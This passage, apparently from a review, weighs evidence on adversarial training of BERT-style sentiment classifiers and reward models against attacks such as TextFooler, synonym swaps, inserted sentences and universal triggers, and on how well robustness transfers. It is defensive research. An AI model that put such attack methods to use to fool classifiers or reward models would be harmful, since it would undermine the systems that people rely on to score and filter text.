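| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |

On IMDB, the protection clearly carried over to other attacks. PWWS's success rate fell nearly as much as TextFooler's, so TextFooler's use of the same word vectors as A2T made little difference there. On MR, the success rate of every unseen attack except PSO fell by less than two percentage points, which is no more than the sampling margin for 1,000 sentences. Yoo and Qi write that their training lowered success rates in all but five cases. The 64 cases span two encoders, two versions of the training and a fourth dataset, and many of the reductions are as small as those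 on MR.

PSO's large drop on IMDB may be partly due to the limit of 5,000 queries per text. Attacks that work with a population of altered reviews need many queries, and the genetic attack in Li, Ma and colleagues' comparison averaged over 6,000 on IMDB. If PSO was already close to the limit against ordinary BERT, many of its searches would run out of queries against a slightly more robust model.

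Some of the protection may also come from varied wording rather than from the attack. Yoo and Qi tried SSMBA, which hides some of the words in a text and has a language model fill them in, without trying to fool the classifier. On IMDB, SSMBA lowered the success rate of A2T's masked-language-model variant from 76.6% to 59.6%, while A2T training lowered it to 61.7%. On MR and Yelp, the success rate was two or three points lower with A2T training than with SSMBA.

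Altinisik and colleagues repeated the A2T training and found a different pattern for TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 82.1% to 77.9% on MR but rose from 80.6% to 86.5% on IMDB. BAE and PSO became less successful on both datasets in both studies, so it is fairly well established that some robustness carries over, but the amount for a given attack was unpredictable. PGD training is even less dependable, because in the same tests it made TextFooler and PSO more successful on IMDB.

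### Ready-made adversarial texts

Defended models do much better on texts already altered to fool another model than against direct attacks. Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained BERT correctly labelled 94.0% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT, but TextFooler succeeded 66.0% of the time when it attacked the trained model directly. On MR, the model correctly labelled 57.6% of the altered texts, and direct attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time. Much of the accuracy on previously altered texts doesn't require a defence, since Si and colleagues got 77% on such IMDB reviews by retraining BERT with only a different random seed.

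Adversarial GLUE is a ready-made test set whose labels people have checked. It mixes several attacks, so it tests a defence against changes that the defence's designers didn't plan for. Bin Zhu and colleagues ran their SST-2 classifiers on it.

| BERT training | Usual version | With learnable step weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.3% | (not applicable) |
| PGD | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| FreeLB | 30.1% | 38.5% |
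| TAVAT | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| TRADES | 31.0% | (not tested) |
| SMART | 23.5% | (not tested) |

All of these scores are below the 50% or so that guessing would give, because the benchmark's makers kept sentences that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. A model can therefore score higher just by making different mistakes from ordinary BERT. The models also rank differently here than under a new attack. SMART was two points more accurate than ordinary BERT under TextFooler, but it is nearly eight points less accurate on this benchmark.

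### When attacker and defender share a word list

Even an attack that wasn't used in training can substitute words the model was trained on. *Searching for an Effective Defender* measured the effect of this overlap on AG News by training three defences twice, once with the attacker's synonyms and once with a separate list. DNE's accuracy under TextFooler was 44.9% with the attacker's list and 28.7% with the separate one. The table gives the gains over ordinary BERT in percentage points.

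| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate list | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 25.8 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| SAFER | 27.5 | 12.7 | 31.9 | 17.7 |
| ASCC | 19.9 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 13.5 |

Under TextFooler, each method loses more than half of its gain with a separate list. Under TextBugger, the loss ranges from about a third of the gain for ASCC to three quarters for DNE.

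Even the smaller gains may overestimate the benefit against an attacker with a very different synonym list. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also had entries in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers had 73% of the defenders' synonyms. If every word has about the same number of synonyms, the attackers could also use roughly half of the swaps that the defenders trained on.

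Training on altered sentences can also expose a model to the attacker's words, though less obviously. Bin Zhu and colleagues added sentences from TextFooler to the SST-2 training set and retrained BERT with their version of PGD. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.06% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy from 89.0% to 92.7%. For RoBERTa, accuracy under attack rose from 11.8% to 59.1%. In the same comparison, two methods designed for such data, AdpMixup and SemRoDe, reached 67.9% and 40.2% accuracy under attack with BERT.

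Bin Zhu and colleagues suggest that attacks share resources, such as lists of replacement words, so altered training sentences leak information even about other attacks. That is plausible, but they tested only with TextFooler, the attack that had supplied the sentences. Leakage also doesn't guarantee a large gain. When Si and colleagues added TextFooler's sentences to the SST-2 training data, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 3.0% to 9.0%. Attacking the retrained model with TextFooler's search but synonyms from WordNet would show how much of the 36-point gain depends on the replacement words.

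### Inserted text

Embedding shifts and synonym swaps add no words to a text, so there is no strong reason to expect training on them to protect a classifier against inserted sentences.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests whether robustness carries over, though not on sentiment. It covers retrievers and rerankers, which score how well a passage answers a search query, and reward models, which score chatbot answers. The retriever is a BERT-base model, so it is the closest to a sentiment classifier. The attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

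| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| Misspellings and simple word edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.0% |
| Embedding shifts (one-step PGD) | 28.2% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All four together | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Only training on inserted text made a large difference, and it didn't always help against other attacks. Gradient-guided swaps needed an average of 62 edits against the ordinary reranker but only 52 against the one trained on insertions. The same training helped the reward model, raising its average from 94 edits to 142. Training on all four kinds of change protected the reranker against both insertions and swaps, raising the average to 151 edits, and slightly improved its rankings.

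An unrelated sentence shouldn't change the label of a film review either, so the same gap probably exists in sentiment classification. The success rates don't carry over, because any rise in the score counts as a success in this study, whereas an attack on a sentiment classifier has to change the label.

Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier against universal triggers, one form of insertion. In each cycle, they searched for triggers that would make the classifier label negative sentences as positive, put these triggers in front of training sentences and trained for up to five epochs. They ran 100 cycles in about two hours.

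| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original sentences, plus triggers on 60% of them | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original sentences, plus triggers on all of them | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Sentences with triggers only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 12% to 48%, but the 12% comes from an earlier experiment with more natural triggers, and this one started at 3%. Arockiaraj and colleagues were surprised that leaving out the original sentences worked best, and they suggest that triggers make the training data more varied. They also report a good deal of randomness between runs.

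This result is weak evidence about transformers or unseen attacks. Some example sentences in the paper contain a placeholder for unknown words, which BERT rarely needs, so the classifier probably used a fixed vocabulary of whole words. The test triggers also came from the same kind of search as the training triggers. Training on negative sentences that begin with a phrase like "wondrously radiant vitality" also partly teaches the model to ignore praise at the start of a review.

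Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that most defences handle changes to characters, words or whole sentences, but not all three, and fail against changes they weren't designed for. Their method, which doesn't require knowing the attack, uses a large language model to write several versions of each incoming text with the same meaning, then averages the detector's scores for them. An attack that relies on exact wording should lose most of its effect, because the new versions are worded differently.

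This method was developed for hate speech, rumours and extremist content. It assumes that the altered text keeps the meaning of the original, which a sentiment classifier would need some extra way to guarantee. If TextFooler has changed "warm" to "tepid" in a film review, a faithful paraphrase will also call the film tepid, and averaging will not restore the original praise. The system would also have to call a language model for every review it scores.

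### Accuracy on reviews from another source

A classifier trained on film reviews may be used on restaurant reviews. To test this kind of transfer, Altinisik and colleagues measured how accurately their BERT models, each trained on IMDB or MR, classified unaltered Yelp reviews.

| Training | Trained on IMDB, tested on Yelp | Trained on MR, tested on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.24% | 87.06% |
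| PGD | 92.11% | 88.16% |
| Consistency loss | 92.09% | 81.80% |
| Back-translation | 91.50% | 87.77% |
| SSMBA | 91.17% | 87.72% |
| A2T | 89.97% | 83.62% |
| A2T, masked language model | 89.15% | 81.79% |
| BERT-Attack | 90.04% | 80.41% |

PGD raised accuracy on Yelp by about one point, whether the model was trained on IMDB or MR. All three kinds of training on altered sentences lowered it, by one to two points for models trained on IMDB and by three to seven for models trained on MR. These losses were hard to predict from accuracy on the original dataset. The model trained on MR with BERT-Attack's sentences lost only 0.7 points on MR, but 6.7 on Yelp.

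The consistency loss results suggest that findings for PGD may not hold for every embedding-space method. On MR, the consistency loss raised accuracy from 85.27% to 86.49%, almost as much as PGD, but on Yelp the same model was more than five points worse than ordinary BERT. The Yelp result doesn't fit Altinisik and colleagues' conclusion that embedding-space training generalises best. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so one bad run could explain the drop on Yelp, and run-to-run variation could also account for PGD's gains of about a point.

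Yoo and Qi reach the opposite conclusion about A2T, reporting that it improved accuracy on a new dataset in six of eight cases. But those gains range from 0.03 to 0.93 points, while the accuracy of BERT trained on MR fell 2.15 points, from 90.60% to 88.45%. The average change across all eight cases is only 0.01 points.

For models trained on MR, the two studies agree quite well. Both found that A2T reduced BERT's accuracy on new data, by 2.2 points in one study and 3.4 in the other. When the replacements came from a masked language model, accuracy fell by 5.3 points in both. The studies disagree about BERT trained on IMDB, where A2T raised accuracy by 0.4 points in Yoo and Qi's tests and lowered it by 1.3 in Altinisik and colleagues'.

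Altinisik and colleagues blame word replacements that change a text's meaning and so make its training label wrong. This would also explain why the harm is greater on MR. A 20-word sentence often has only one or two words that express the opinion, so a single bad replacement can reverse it, whereas a long review repeats its opinion several times.

### Whether robustness survives a move to new data

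Neither of those studies attacked its models on the new reviews, so they measure only whether accuracy carries over. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, attacked models after moving them between datasets, although the task was detecting biased text. They trained each model on 12,000 texts about one kind of bias (hate speech, political bias or gender bias) and then on 600 texts about another. For comparison, they trained the same model on the 600 texts alone. They attacked both versions with TextFooler and A2T.

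The extra training usually made a model slightly more accurate and more vulnerable to attack. On gender bias, BERT's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, while the average attack success rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8%. Across ten models and three target datasets, the success rate rose in 25 of 30 cases. The experiment doesn't show that the change of topic caused the higher success rates, because the transferred models were also trained on 21 times as much text. Training a third version on 12,600 texts, all from the target dataset, would separate the two possible causes.

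Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on the three datasets in turn, with and without adversarial examples making up 10% of the data. The table gives A2T's success rate after training on all three.

| Dataset, in training order | Ordinary training | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 21.6% | 25.3% |
| Political bias | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| Gender bias | 33.1% | 26.4% |

The adversarial examples helped most on the last dataset and not at all on the first, hate speech. Later training didn't make the model easier to fool on hate speech, where A2T's success rate fell between the first and last tests from 30.6% to 21.6% with ordinary training and from 33.9% to 25.3% with adversarial examples. But with ordinary training, clean accuracy on hate speech also fell, from 78.1% to 69.9%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed, so the lower success rate doesn't mean the model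 withstood many more attacks. These figures contradict Turbal and colleagues' claim that adversarial training lowers the success rate especially on the first dataset.

All the review datasets in these comparisons are in English, so they can't show whether a defence trained in one language would protect a classifier in another.

### Other encoders

Wang and Lin's MR tests suggest that a perturbation size that suits BERT may be wrong for another encoder. Training on altered sentences depends less on perturbation size, because a synonym is the same word in every model, however far apart the embeddings are. Yoo and Qi's results fit that explanation, as A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa on all three review datasets, from 95.2% to 82.4% on IMDB, from 94.4% to 91.0% on MR and from 74.5% to 68.7% on Yelp. BAE, PWWS and PSO also succeeded less often against RoBERTa on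 all three.

In Bin Zhu and colleagues' tests on Adversarial GLUE, PGD helped newer encoders less, raising scores by 7.8 points for BERT, 5.1 for RoBERTa and 1.7 for DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa-v3 had less to gain because it already scored 55.4% without any defence. It may have started higher because the benchmark's makers didn't use it to select their examples. Learnable step weights added another ten points for DeBERTa-v3 on this benchmark, but only half a point under a new TextFooler attack.

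### Larger models and large language models

Turbal and colleagues' figures don't suggest that size alone makes a classifier robust, so they don't weaken the case for adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three bias datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on the target only | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
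| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 50.0% | 48.8% |

Turbal and colleagues stress that larger models lose less robustness in transfer, and the averages in the table support this. However, when trained on the target alone, the three models with more than a billion parameters were easier to fool than any of the smaller ones. Size may not be the reason, because Turbal and colleagues trained these three with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed, whereas they adjusted all the weights of the smaller models.

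Embedding-space training can help a reward model, at least modestly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests the same word-level attacks on two versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama reward model, one undefended and one trained with PGD. The table shows the average number of edits the attacks needed.

| Attack | Retriever (BERT-base) | Reward model (Llama, 3 billion) |
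|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and simple word edits | 63 → 80 | 98 → 148 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 16 → 17 | 94 → 123 |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 34 → 36 | 49 → 66 |

PGD training made attacks on the Llama model take a third to a half more effort and left its accuracy on human preferences unchanged. The attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time, though with a very generous limit of up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step. The Llama model gained more robustness than the smaller BERT retriever, but the two perform different tasks, which may explain the difference rather than model size. For chatbots, the paper cites earlier work in which PGD-style training often improved robustness to several families of attack but caused some loss in performance.

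None of these experiments attacks a large language model on sentiment, and models of two or three billion parameters are small by current standards. The results therefore do not show how robust a current large model would be to TextFooler on film reviews. A firm that uses such a model through an online service could not apply embedding-space training, because the training requires access to the model's weights.

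Bin Zhu and colleagues give a different reason to keep working on small encoders, which is that they classify better than large language models. In their test on SMS spam, BERT reached 99.5% accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from early 2025, reached 87.7% with instructions alone and 95.5% with two worked examples. This is poor evidence about sentiment classification today because the task was different, newer models have since replaced DeepSeek-R1, and BERT had learned from a labelled training set while DeepSeek-R1 saw at most two examples.

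The BERT figures are also inconsistent. About 13% of the messages are spam, so the reported precision of 94.4% and recall of 91.2% imply an accuracy of about 98%. A naive Bayes classifier based on word counts scored higher than BERT on F1, which combines precision and recall (93.1% versus 92.6%). The test used unaltered messages, so it doesn't show which model is more robust to attacks.
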